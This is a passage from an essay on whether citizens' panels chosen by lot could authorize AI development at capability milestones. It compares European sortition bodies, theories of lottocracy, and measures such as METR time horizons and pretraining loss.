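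The entries are specific enough to be checked. The request on reading contained 16 recommendations. Since 2024 the annual selection of books for schools has included at least one foreign-language or bilingual title, as the panel asked. In 2025 the City added 50,000 euros to replace missing and worn books. Members also wanted speech therapists in schools, but that scheme was suspended until the City could recruit one. They suggested using TikTok's book reviewers to interest children in reading. City staff run lessons about such material but prefer YouTube and advise against TikTok.

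The answers on housing are vaguer. The panel wanted to require owners in every block of flats to vote on energy renovation at their annual meeting, which would have required a change in national law. Ville de Paris replied by describing its climate agency's plans to publicise the help available. The members also asked for a label for property managers who were good at renovation, and the City said it would study how to promote an existing certificate.

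The City would probably have run several of these programmes anyway, so even an accurate "done" does not prove that the panel changed anything. The City also assesses its own progress. That is tolerable for book exchanges, but if an AI panel had approved a stage on condition that the developer fix certain faults, the developer should not be the one to report that it had fixed them. The certifier would have to check, and report to someone who remembered why the panel had set the condition.

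Timing would be another difficulty. The first follow-up meeting took place 13 months after the council adopted the requests, and the next AI milestone could arrive sooner than that.

For three years after their term, former members may also attend a forum that meets before each City council session, where residents question representatives of the executive about the agenda. Attending gives former members no authority. Members of several other participatory bodies can attend too.

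### Paris after the 2026 election

The new council elected Emmanuel Grégoire mayor on 29 March 2026 with 103 of 163 votes, according to Ville de Paris' *Emmanuel Grégoire officially elected mayor of Paris* (2026). Grégoire is a Socialist, like his predecessor, Anne Hidalgo, so this was a weak test of whether the Assembly could survive a change of mayor.

The new team is open to sortition. The city magazine, À Paris (2026), announced in its summer issue that a citizens' convention would meet every year, bringing together Parisians drawn by lot and associated public figures (*personnalités associées*). It also promised citizens' assemblies in the districts on long-term questions, and local votes open to residents of any nationality aged 16 or over. These are close to what the 2024–25 panel had proposed. But the article does not mention the city-wide Assembly. Nor does the published portfolio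 of Marine Rosset, the deputy mayor now responsible for participation, which covers conventions, citizens' referendums and the participatory budget.

The first of the yearly conventions began on 18 May 2026. It dealt with the safety of children in schools and after-school care, following a scandal over violence and sexual abuse by staff. Eighty parents, drawn by lot from 1,500 volunteers, worked on it in May and June, according to their report (Ville de Paris, 2026). The convention was smaller and much quicker than a panel of the Assembly, and it represented parents rather than residents in general.

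It also answered a question the City had set. The main opposition group, Paris Liberté, complained in the same issue of the magazine that the mayor had refused its demand for a council inquiry into the scandal. A convention can recommend better protection, but an inquiry might have established what officials had known and when. The parents may well have done good work, but an executive that decides when citizens meet, and on what question, can have them discuss its plans instead of examining its record.

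It is unclear whether the City has drawn a fourth panel of the Assembly or means to. The 2021 resolution that created the Assembly calls for a permanent body, and the council's 2023 rules gave it the right to submit bills. The City also made the Assembly one of its commitments to the Open Government Partnership, an international organisation that promotes transparency, but the Partnership's *Paris citizens' assembly* gives October 2026 as the end date. A body of this kind can disappear without being abolished. If the City never holds the next lottery, the rules can remain in force with no members to use them.

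This would be a serious weakness in AI authorization, though its effect would depend on the default rule. If development had to stop until a panel approved it, a government that failed to convene one would block the companies, which would soon complain. If development could continue without a panel's approval until one met, a government could let everything through by doing nothing. Setting a fixed date for each lottery and giving an official outside the government a legal duty to hold it would help in either case.

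### The Brussels climate assembly

The Brussels regional government launched a permanent citizens' assembly on climate, whose first panel met in 2023. According to Dheur's (2024) master's thesis on the assembly, it has 60 to 100 citizens, and the region's environment agency, Brussels Environment, oversees it. Each panel serves for one cycle, discusses one environmental theme and sends recommendations to the government.

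The departing panel chooses the theme for the next cycle, and some of its members stay on as a follow-up committee. The government gives a formal answer after three months and reports again after a year.

The handover of the theme keeps politicians from choosing the question, which they can still do with the Paris shortlists. It may suit the members less well, because they spend their term on something that other people thought important. In an AI body, the milestones would already fix the main subject, so a departing panel could instead leave its successors a list of questions, such as whether the company had reported accidents on time or whether the jobs it promised had appeared. The new members could add to the list or ignore it, but they would know what had worried the people who gave the previous approval.

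The two deadlines serve different purposes. After three months, a government can say which recommendations it accepts, but it takes longer to see whether it has acted on them. The follow-up committee asks about this later. Former members are well suited to the task because they know what each recommendation was meant to achieve and can recognise a response that follows its wording but misses its purpose.

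The first cycle produced about 80 recommendations. It is not clear how many the government carried out, and the politics of the following years would have made it hard for any minister to complete the list. Brussels voted in June 2024, around when the one-year report was due. The parties then failed to form a government for more than 600 days, during which the outgoing ministers stayed on as caretakers with little scope for new policy. Seven parties reached an agreement on 12 February 2026, as The Brussels Times' *White smoke* (2026) reported. By late March, Ans Persoons was responsible for the environment and climate, and Parlement de la Région de Bruxelles-Capitale's *Compte rendu intégral* (2026) lists her as state secretary. Whether the new government will continue the assembly remains uncertain.

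Unlike the Paris case, the long vacancy shows that a government could be willing to answer its citizens but unable to, because nobody has a majority. An authorization body would be less vulnerable to this if its own vote settled the matter, since it would not have to wait for a minister's reply. But it would still need a budget, staff and someone to enforce a refusal. Lawmakers would have to provide for these in advance, in case there is no functioning government when a milestone is reached.

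### The mixed committees in Brussels

Since 2021 the Brussels parliament has also convened deliberative committees, which are separate from the climate assembly. In each one, 15 members of parliament sit with 45 residents drawn by lot. A committee takes up one topic and then dissolves. The first dealt with 5G mobile networks. Citizens and legislators discuss the recommendations together and then vote separately. The citizens' vote is advisory and the legislators' vote decides whether a recommendation passes, but legislators who reject one that most of the citizens supported have to explain why.

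In this case the procedure is permanent, but the citizens have no continuing body of their own. Only the legislators provide continuity, since they may sit on several committees in a row. Because the legislators hear the same evidence as the citizens, they find it harder to dismiss the result as uninformed. The objection to using this model for AI is that experienced politicians could easily dominate citizens who first encountered the subject a few weeks earlier, and would bring their party's position on the AI industry into the discussions.

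### East Belgium

East Belgium has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants and a 25-member parliament that controls matters such as education and social care. In February 2019 the parliament voted unanimously to establish a permanent citizens' dialogue. East Belgium divides the work between two kinds of citizens' body, whereas Paris and Brussels each give all of it to one panel.

The permanent Citizens' Council has 24 members, who serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months. It chooses the topics, decides how large each assembly will be and how long it will last, and tracks what politicians do with the results. It leaves the recommendations to a citizens' assembly of 25 to 50 people, drawn by lot from the population, who typically meet over three weekends and then disband. Early assemblies worked on nursing care, inclusive education and housing. New Council members are drawn by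 lot from people who have already sat in an assembly. A permanent secretary on the parliament's staff supports both bodies.

Council members, the government, parliamentary groups and any resident who collects 100 signatures can propose topics, and the Council chooses among them.

When an assembly finishes, its members present their recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister must then reply to each one, and give reasons if they reject it. Within a year there is another public session on what the committee and minister have carried out. The parliament can reject every recommendation, but it must do so in front of the members who made them.

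El Herfi, Kies and Paulis (2025) compared eight permanent or recurring mechanisms in Belgium, France, Germany, Austria and the European Union. Their study, *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?*, was written for the parliament of Luxembourg, which was considering something similar. They judged East Belgium's mechanism to be the most firmly built into law and politics. The EU's citizens' panels were at the other end of the range, with no formal legal basis. Most of the eight were strictly advisory. They cited East Belgium as an example of how good integration with a parliament can have tangible effects on public policy, but found that the effect of all such bodies depends heavily on political commitment.

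This is encouraging, but the setting is easy. In a community of that size, many residents can speak to a member of parliament in person, and nursing care or inclusive schooling seldom threatens a powerful industry. El Herfi and colleagues did not think Luxembourg, which is several times larger, could copy any of the eight directly. They did recommend several things East Belgium has, including a stable legal framework, support from all parties and a permanent citizens' council independent of both parliament and government. They also suggested citizens' follow-up committees.

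Separating the tasks could suit AI quite well. A permanent council would oversee the reviews, keep the file of past conditions and choose extra witnesses, while a new assembly for each milestone heard the evidence and voted. Companies would know the council members' names for up to 18 months and might court them, but would gain less by it, because the people who gave or refused approval would be drawn only shortly before the review. The council would still have influence over the result, since whoever chooses the witnesses and frames the question can tilt the answer a good deal, even without a vote.

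### What remains when the members leave

The three institutions preserve different things when their members go home.

| | Paris Assembly | Brussels climate assembly | East Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement of members | All 100 together | A new panel each cycle | A third of the Council every six months; a new assembly for each topic |
| Choice of topic | The members, partly from the executive's shortlist | The previous panel | The Council |
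| Official response | Council votes on requests and bills | Government answers after three months and after a year | Committee and minister reply, with reasons for any refusal |
| Role of former members | Follow-up meetings, and a forum for three years | Follow-up committee | Eligible for the Council |
| Origin | City council resolution | Regional government initiative | Decree of parliament |

In Paris, the knowledge that remains after a panel leaves is mostly held by officials. Belon began the homelessness project knowing about as little of the subject as the members did, and had learned it thoroughly by the time they left. Every permanent body needs staff like this, because a new panel could not manage without them. But after a few cycles the staff would have seen every review and each panel only one, so members would find it hard to question an official's account of what their predecessors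 meant. A new panel could check that account if earlier panels had given written reasons for each decision and it could call their former members as witnesses.

East Belgium comes closest to keeping the memory of past decisions among citizens. Just after a replacement, eight of the Council's 24 members are new, eight have served for six months and eight for a year, so there is always someone who can explain earlier decisions to the newcomers. But the whole membership changes within 18 months. If AI milestones came two years apart, no one on such a council would have served during the previous approval, and the staggered terms would have preserved its working habits better than its knowledge of that decision. Lawmakers could lengthen the terms or bring former members back for each review, as Brussels does with its follow-up committee.

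The legal origin of each body matters most when politicians lose interest. East Belgium's dialogue rests on a decree, so a parliament that wanted to end it would have to repeal the decree and defend the decision in public. The decree protects the dialogue's influence less well, since parliament can keep the dialogue running and reject its recommendations. An AI body that could withhold approval would not depend on politicians' goodwill in the same way, but politicians and the companies it regulated would have a much stronger reason to want it abolished than anyone has had in East Belgium.

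## Proposals for legislatures chosen by lot

In Paris, Brussels and East Belgium, elected politicians make the final decisions, so nobody there has had to justify letting people chosen by lot overrule a parliament. A panel that could stop a company from training an AI system would need such a justification. The most developed ones come from political theorists who want citizens chosen by lot to make laws. Some would keep an elected chamber as well, while others favour lottocracy, in which legislatures chosen by lot replace elected ones.

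The main precedent for legislatures chosen by lot is ancient Athens. In *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition*, Bouricius (2013) describes how, from 402 BC, the popular assembly could call for a new law, but only a panel of 1,001 citizens over the age of 30, drawn by lot, could pass it, by a vote after hearing both sides. Athens excluded women, held slaves and had at most 60,000 eligible citizens, so it proves little about a modern state. But people chosen by lot held final power over legislation there, which they have almost never held since.

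### Why a lottery might confer authority

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argued for lottocracy in a 2014 article, *Against Elections*, and at length in the 2024 book *Lottocracy*. Guerrero (2025), in *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People*, argues that wealthy donors dominate both main American parties. Boston Review's *Lottocracy*, a critical review of the book, explains that Guerrero traces this power to voters' ignorance. Most voters have no time to master a subject like trade policy, and they often cannot tell whether their representatives have solved a problem. Representatives therefore have little to fear from voters and much to gain from the rich. People chosen by lot would need no campaign money, and as full-time members they would have time to learn.

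On this view, a legislature's authority comes from its results. In *Lottocracy*, another review of the book, Greene (2026) says that Guerrero judges institutions by how well they enable people to solve practical problems of moral importance. Boston Review's critic asks why, in that case, experts should not decide alone, as engineers do with bridges. The question is difficult for Guerrero because he believes that political problems have objectively correct answers. The objection is weaker if there is no correct answer to how much risk a country should accept from AI.

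Other defences depend less on results. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, and the members' vote should resemble what the whole public would decide with the same time and information. The second defence fits AI authorization well because it offers a way to measure "public buy-in", but the resemblance is only approximate. If 55% of a fully informed public would approve a stage of AI development, a simple majority of a randomly drawn panel of 151 would refuse it about 11% of the time. With 401 members, the figure falls to about 2%.

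The proposals differ most in how they divide the work. Suppose, for example, that a developer's current system matches skilled professionals at most work done on a computer. The developer applies to train a successor that the certifier expects to carry out AI research without human direction, which the law treats as a capability milestone.

### Single-issue legislatures

Guerrero would replace a general legislature such as the US Congress with many smaller ones, each covering one subject. In the 2014 version, quoted in The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014), each has 300 members serving three-year terms, and 100 leave each year. The 2024 book has 20 legislatures of 450 members each, with 150 replaced each year. Each legislature covers a single subject because its members are amateurs, who can learn one field properly but not all of them, according to Equality by Lot's *Alexander Guerrero*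 (2014). Service would be voluntary. Members would be paid at least $100,000 a year, and those who already earned more would get 10% more than their usual income.

Boston Review describes a procedure in which campaign and citizens' groups submit proposals, and members in their second or third year choose which ones to take up. During a learning phase, the legislature then hears from experts, perhaps drawn at random from a database, and from advocates who have shown public support through signatures or endorsements. A separate assembly of experienced members supervises the choice of speakers. When five proposals remain, any citizen can follow five day-long discussions of them, and a poll of those who did so guides the members before they deliberate and vote.

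The poll is a curious addition. In Equality by Lot's *Alex Guerrero* (2014), a comment apparently by Guerrero describes community consultation as a way of hearing different perspectives and rejects "counting heads", which is what a poll does. The poll would also include only people who could spare a week. If the subject were AI, many of them might work for AI companies or for groups opposed to those companies.

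An AI legislature of this kind would write the law that defined the milestones as well as answer the developer's application, and it could decline to take up the application at all. If the default rule stopped development in the meantime, the 300 senior members could refuse permission without a vote of the full body by leaving the application off the agenda. A law that gave every certified application a hearing by a fixed date would prevent this. It would also make it harder for companies to flood the legislature with proposals that distract it from stricter regulation, a tactic that worries Boston Review's critic.

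### Separate bodies for separate tasks

Terrill Bouricius, a former Vermont state legislator, thinks that no single body chosen by lot can do everything well. One difficulty is the trade-off between long and short terms. Another is that discussion helps people solve problems but can also lead a group to follow its most confident members or split into camps. Bouricius therefore divides lawmaking among several bodies, all but one of them chosen by lot:

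- An Agenda Council chooses the topics, and citizens can add others by petition.
- Interest Panels of about a dozen volunteers each draft proposals. There can be many of them on one topic.
- A Review Panel of about 150 people holds hearings and turns the drafts into one bill. Its members serve overlapping terms of perhaps three years and do not choose their subject.
- A Policy Jury of at least 400 people, called for that bill alone, hears the case for and against it. The jurors then vote by secret ballot without discussing it.
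- A Rules Council sets the procedures, and an Oversight Council hires and fires the staff and hears complaints that they gave biased presentations.

Bouricius expects governments to adopt parts of this scheme, perhaps for a single policy area. Six years after the article appeared, East Belgium set up a permanent council and temporary assemblies that divide the work in a similar way, though the assemblies only advise.

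In the AI example, the capability milestones would largely set the agenda, leaving the Agenda Council little to decide. Several Interest Panels might then draft rival sets of conditions for the developer, perhaps one panel of the company's engineers, another of safety researchers, and a third of people whose jobs were at risk. The Review Panel would question them all and settle the terms, and a new jury would accept or reject them. As in East Belgium, the long-serving members would have no vote on the final decision, so the company would gain less by courting them.

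The ban on discussion is harder to defend for AI development. Bouricius wants to protect jurors from social pressure, and cites research showing that independent judgements are often better than group judgements. But most jurors would serve for no more than a week, and one who misread a 2% risk over five years as a 2% risk every year might have no chance to discover the mistake. Letting jurors question both sides in open session would catch some of these mistakes without allowing jurors to lobby each other.

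### A chamber beside an elected one

In 2018 the communication scholar John Gastil and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright made a more cautious proposal in *Legislature by Lot*. They would place a chamber chosen by lot beside an elected one, with equal standing and an equally wide range of subjects. Members would serve for two years with the option of two more, or for five years with about a fifth replaced annually. They would earn as much as elected legislators and cast their final votes in secret. Before starting, they would be offered three months' pay to withdraw, which should weed out people who came only for the salary. An Oversight Commission, perhaps made up of members of both chambers, former members and government appointees, would manage the training and staff.

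Gastil and Wright would keep the elected chamber for three reasons. Political parties develop programmes and help people with little money to act together. Some conflicts between interests call for bargaining by negotiators with authority to make concessions. And elections let people work their way up from local office and become skilled politicians. Bouricius (2018) replies in *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition* that the benefits of keeping elections are illusory.

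In such a legislature, the developer's permission would be a bill that both chambers would have to pass. Committees in each chamber would hear evidence. Because the chamber chosen by lot would also deal with hospitals, schools and taxes, a member who cared little about AI could trade a vote on the bill for support on another issue.

The political theorist Alex Zakaras's proposal in *Lot and Democratic Representation* is closer to AI authorization. He would replace the US federal and state senates with citizens' chambers that could approve or veto the elected house's bills but not write or amend them. For each bill it decided to review, the chamber would draw a committee by lot from its members. The committee would hold hearings for weeks or months before the whole chamber voted. Members would spend two months observing the previous session before their own began. They would have to accept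 public scrutiny of their finances for several years, and could not take another political office for five years after leaving.

An elected parliament would set the terms of the developer's permission in a bill, which the citizens would accept or veto. If parliament attached weak conditions, the citizens could not strengthen them and could only send the bill back, preferably with a written explanation.

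### Landemore's open democracy

Hélène Landemore's 2020 book *Open Democracy* describes a political system in which ordinary citizens, not just professional politicians, can govern. Its main institution is the "open mini-public", an assembly of roughly 150 to 1,000 people chosen by lot, who may set the agenda and make laws. Online platforms and public forums connect the assembly with everyone else. Citizens outside it can also propose laws or demand a referendum on one it has passed.

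Landemore expects such assemblies to decide well. Equality by Lot's *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014) summarises an earlier version of her argument, which draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, people who approach a problem in different ways can do better as a group than the most able individuals. The most able tend to think alike and get stuck at the same points, where someone in a mixed group can often find a way to improve on the solution. Landemore wants members to share what they know through discussion and then decide by majority vote.

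Hong and Page assume that everyone can recognise a better answer once someone has found it. This is reasonable when a panel is looking for gaps in a developer's monitoring plan, but not when it is deciding whether new medicines are worth a 2% risk of catastrophe. In a conversation with Landemore, Wisdom of Crowds' *what if we fired all the politicians*, the writer Osita Nwanevu similarly argues that the deepest political conflicts concern values, and that no expert testimony can settle whether the state should be able to execute someone. Landemore thinks deliberation can make progress even on moral questions such as euthanasia. It may well do so, but members who still disagreed about acceptable risk would have to vote. The losers might accept the vote as fair, but they would have no particular reason to think the majority wiser than they were.

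An assembly reviewing AI development would publish the evidence and draft conditions online and invite comments while it worked. Its decision would stand unless enough citizens demanded a referendum.

| Proposal | Who frames the question | Who hears the evidence | Who gives or refuses permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerrero | Outside groups submit proposals; senior members choose among them | All 450 members of an AI legislature | The same 450 members |
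| Bouricius | The Agenda Council, then the panels that draft the terms | The Review Panel at length, the jury briefly | A new jury of at least 400 |
| Gastil and Wright | Either chamber | Committees of both chambers | Both chambers |
| Zakaras | The elected chamber | A committee drawn from the citizens' chamber | The elected chamber, then the citizens' chamber |
| Landemore | The assembly, with proposals from the public | The assembly, with comments from the public | The assembly, unless citizens force a referendum |

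### Asking everyone else to defer

The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports citizens' panels that advise, but not panels that make binding decisions. Her argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) starts from the fact that members change their minds as they learn, which supporters of sortition regard as a strength. By the end, a panel reflects at best what the public would think after the same process, rather than what it thinks now. People outside the panel have not been through that process, so a binding decision requires them to accept a judgement they did not make and cannot check, from people they do not control. Lafont calls this blind deference. Even people who trust the procedure cannot know whether they would have sided with the panel's majority or its minority after going through it.

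Suppose 70% of the public opposes the next stage of AI development, and after six weekends of hearings 60% of the panel approves it. The members may have learned something important, or the company's witnesses may have misled them, and most people could not tell which. Lafont would have the panel publish its reasons and try to persuade the public before anyone acted on its decision. Rummens and Geenens (2023) similarly object in *Lottocracy Versus Democracy* that members deliberate in a forum largely cut off from other citizens, and so cannot carry out self-government for them.

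Defenders of citizens' panels usually answer the charge that panels require blind trust by pointing out that people already defer to courts, central banks and drug regulators whose reasoning they cannot follow. If the alternative is a ministry that meets in private with the developer, a panel may well require less blind trust. The comparison with courts and regulators is only partly reassuring, because they usually work under laws that voters can get their representatives to change, and an AI panel should too.

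Lafont's 2024 book with the political theorist Nadia Urbinati, *The Lottocratic Mentality*, extends the critique to what voters would lose. They write that voters "shape the political/ideological space within which the elected representatives must operate", a passage that Boston Review's critic quotes with approval. A change of governing party alters policy on war, taxes and immigration in ways that voters can largely predict. The critic calculates that about 99.997% of citizens in Guerrero's system would have no direct influence on policy at any given time.

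According to Greene, Guerrero answers that each person would have about a 12% lifetime chance of serving on some body chosen by lot, and that this is worth more than a minuscule chance of deciding an election. But the 20 federal legislatures would account for very little of that 12%. They would take in 3,000 new members a year, or 180,000 over 60 years, in a country with about 260 million adults. Each adult would have a less than 0.1% chance of serving in one, so the rest must come from many other bodies. The answer hardly works for AI, because if six reviews each used a new panel of 150, only about one adult in 290,000 would ever serve.

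Brennan and Freiman object to consoling people with the thought that someone demographically similar will be among the members, because they think this treats individuals as tokens of their groups. Bouricius would not offer that consolation. Nobody expects jurors of a particular race to answer to other people of that race, and members of a Policy Jury would likewise vote for whatever they thought best. This is a good defence of how members should behave, but it means nobody is obliged to listen to a citizen who disagrees with the decision.

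### Authorization and removal

One objection to a legislature chosen by lot is that voters do not choose its members and cannot dismiss them. Zakaras takes this seriously, because many theorists believe that representatives must be authorized by the people they represent and answerable to them. Zakaras replies with a distinction from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who cannot attend a committee could send a "responsive" representative, who asks for instructions, or an "indicative" one, who has similar attitudes and will probably decide as they would without asking. By adopting a fair lottery through a constitutional amendment, citizens would authorize indicative representatives and exercise their control at the moment of selection.

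Zakaras also argues that making members stand for re-election would do harm, because they would start trying to please supporters and donors and stop deciding as ordinary people in their position would. Zakaras adds that elected politicians in their final term do not face the voters again either.

The reply depends on who accepts a seat. If people enthusiastic about technology were more willing to spend months on an AI panel, the members would differ from the public in an attitude that bears directly on their decisions, and quotas for age and education might not correct this. Indicative representation also doesn't help much after a disaster, when the public wants to hold someone responsible. Gastil and Wright would let the chamber expel a member by a large majority for serious misconduct, but that would not cover an honest mistake.

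In discussing accountability, Guerrero separates members' moral duty to justify themselves from the political threat of losing office, and argues that lottocracy preserves what is valuable in the duty. Greene replies that the threat often encourages people to take the duty seriously. A panel member who votes in secret and then goes home would have only conscience as a motive. That may be enough for most people, since jurors generally take their work seriously, but there is little evidence about decisions on this scale.

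### All-purpose chambers and rapid rotation

The political theorists David Owen and Graham Smith favour sortition but reject Gastil and Wright's version of it. In *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate* (2018), they found no precedent for a body chosen by lot that held significant public power without rotating its members quickly. Athenians served on the Council of 500 for a year at a time. Each group of 50 members led it for a tenth of the year, with a new chairman each day, and courts sat for only one day.

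Members who served for up to five years and kept their committee seats would become obvious targets for lobbyists, and would have no party to protect them. If the chamber also set its own agenda, members who wanted their favourite issue discussed would have to form alliances, much as party politicians do, and those who failed might take little interest in the issues chosen.

Owen and Smith instead propose a pool of about 6,000 citizens, replaced every year or two, with compulsory service. For each bill the elected chamber sent over, a lottery would assign 150 to 300 members of the pool to study it with trained facilitators for up to 25 days. Those members could not serve in the next session. Lobbying the pool in advance would be expensive, because a company that wanted ten friendly members on an AI panel of 200 would on average have to win over 300 members of the pool, most of whom would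 never work on AI.

Like East Belgium's council, this arrangement has the weakness that all its members might be replaced between one milestone and the next. Bouricius offers a partial solution, since some Review Panel members might remember the previous approval without having a vote on the next one.

Gastil and Wright prefer a general chamber because policies affect one another. For example, approving a system that could replace many office workers might be acceptable only with better unemployment insurance. A body that dealt only with AI could ask for that insurance but could not provide it.

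### Small samples and lasting organisations

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a more basic objection. In their view, democracy depends on "publics", which are groups of people who organise around a shared problem, argue with one another for years and learn to live with compromises. A small random sample that meets and disbands cannot do this, however carefully it reasons. Losers in politics accept defeat largely because they expect another chance to win, and their organisations will still be there to pursue it.

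They illustrate this with the rules for distributing donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate over a new algorithm, until patients and donors' families got involved. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most people could accept, though few loved it. Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition of churches, Islamic centres, childcare providers and rural groups in Minnesota. In 2022 the Supreme Court's abortion ruling delighted some of its members and infuriated others. Years of regular meetings had taught the members how to bargain, and they stayed together long enough to help pass a large package of social legislation the following year.

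If a trade union agreed to conditions for the developer's new system, its leaders could defend the agreement to the members, whereas a panel member who belonged to the union could not commit anybody to the conditions. Greene similarly worries that a reform movement would have nowhere to direct its energy under lottocracy, because it could not vote the government out.

Lasting organisations also have failings in AI policy. AI companies are already well organised, while people whose jobs may disappear in five years often do not know it yet. The kidney debate also took far longer than any AI review could. A sensible compromise would let organised groups give evidence and draft conditions, as Bouricius allows, and leave the vote to people chosen by lot. Farrell and Han accept a secondary role for citizens' juries, and think longer-lasting assemblies could build some of the loyalties that short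 ones lack. Their view favours a standing body over a series of one-off panels, but it conflicts with Owen and Smith's advice to rotate members quickly, because people who meet for 25 days will not form a lasting public.

### A body with only one question to answer

Vandamme (2024) points out in *Democracy without elections and the value of political parties* that many objections to sortition no longer apply when it supplements elections instead of replacing them. A body that could only grant or withhold permission for AI development would be a modest supplement. Parliament would write the law on milestones, could amend it, and would still decide everything else.

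The objection to all-purpose chambers is then much weaker. Members could not trade votes across subjects or fight over the agenda, since the certifier's finding would start each review. Lafont and Urbinati's concern about lost influence also weakens, because people could still vote for a party that promised to loosen the law, tighten it or abolish the body. Reform movements could take their demands to parliament, which could also negotiate compensation for people who lost their jobs. These advantages depend on keeping the panel's power narrow. If it could attach any condition, it would in effect be writing AI policy, and most of the objections would apply again. A panel that could only choose among conditions drafted in advance, or send them back for revision, would avoid much of this problem.

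Blind deference does not weaken in the same way. It is a more serious problem for approvals than for refusals, because another panel can usually reverse a mistaken refusal, while mistakenly approving an irreversible step would expose millions of people to a danger they had neither accepted nor had a chance to vote on.

The two-chamber models of Gastil and Wright and of Zakaras suggest a remedy. A developer's application would need approval from both the panel and parliament. Voters could then identify and remove politicians who had voted for any stage that went ahead. But parliament might block a system that an informed panel wanted, and companies would have to persuade two bodies.

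A referendum could decide when the panel is divided. Owen and Smith describe a rule at the Leeds University students' union, where a proposal passes if 75% of a citizens' panel supports it and fails if fewer than 25% do. Any result in between goes to a binding referendum. Under that rule, the panel that approved the next stage of AI by 60% against the wishes of most of the public would not have had the final say, and its members would have had to persuade the public, which is roughly what Lafont wants. The rule would not satisfy Farrell and Han, because a referendum still gives no organised group a part in the settlement or a reason to defend it afterwards.

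## How a capability milestone would start a review

A panel that could only grant or refuse permission would depend on someone else to tell it when to meet. The sequence might run like this:

1. Lawmakers choose one or more measures of AI ability and fix a level on each.
2. The certifier tests developers' systems against those levels.
3. When a system reaches a level, or comes close, the certifier notifies the developer, the government and the public.
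4. The panel convenes by a set date.
5. A default rule governs what the developer may do until the panel votes.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the measure. By late 2026 there were at least five serious candidates, and none would have worked well alone.

### What to measure

Training compute, the basis of the European and American thresholds, has become a poor guide to capability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and the American reporting threshold would have missed them even if it had still been in force. OpenAI's GPT-5 also took less computation to train than the earlier GPT-4.5,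 as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains.

A combined benchmark score comes closer to what people mean by ability. The research group Epoch AI merges results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a statistical method that accounts for each test's difficulty. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174. Combining tests helps because a single test becomes less useful as models approach its maximum score. Scores on MMLU, once a standard exam for language models, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly exceed 93%, and a law that set its milestone at 95% would never have started a review.

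If a milestone is supposed to mean that AI matches skilled professionals at most computer work, Epoch's index could reach the chosen number well before that is true. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something easier to picture. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI models. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they then fit a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

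P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a − b log t)</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs, and a and b describe the model. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

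These estimates can be very rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and staff had often guessed how long a person would need for them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth barely changed. Milestones at every tenfold increase would also be unevenly spaced in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates from data on 228 tasks and 26 models that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

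A model's long time horizon on software tasks also proves little about its judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The thresholds in company safety frameworks are based on possible harms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, to compare how often each group succeeds. A panel would most want to hear about this kind of result. But such tests are slow and specialised, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected of them.

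The newest candidate is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. If p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(log p<sub>1</sub> + log p<sub>2</sub> + … + log p<sub>N</sub>) / N

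A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, it falls as far in about seven weeks as it used to in a year.

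| Measure | Recent value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Under 10<sup>26</sup> operations for most 2026 Claude models | Better methods produce stronger models from the same computation |
| Combined benchmark score | 174 on Epoch's index | A high score can coexist with poor results at ordinary work |
| Time horizon | Up to 27 hours | Wide margins of error, and mostly software |
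| Dangerous-capability threshold | Differs by company and by danger | Slow tests, and the company sets the level |
| Perplexity | Loss falling by about 0.156 a year at OpenAI | Omits everything a model learns after pretraining |

### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the perplexity figures, he also proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

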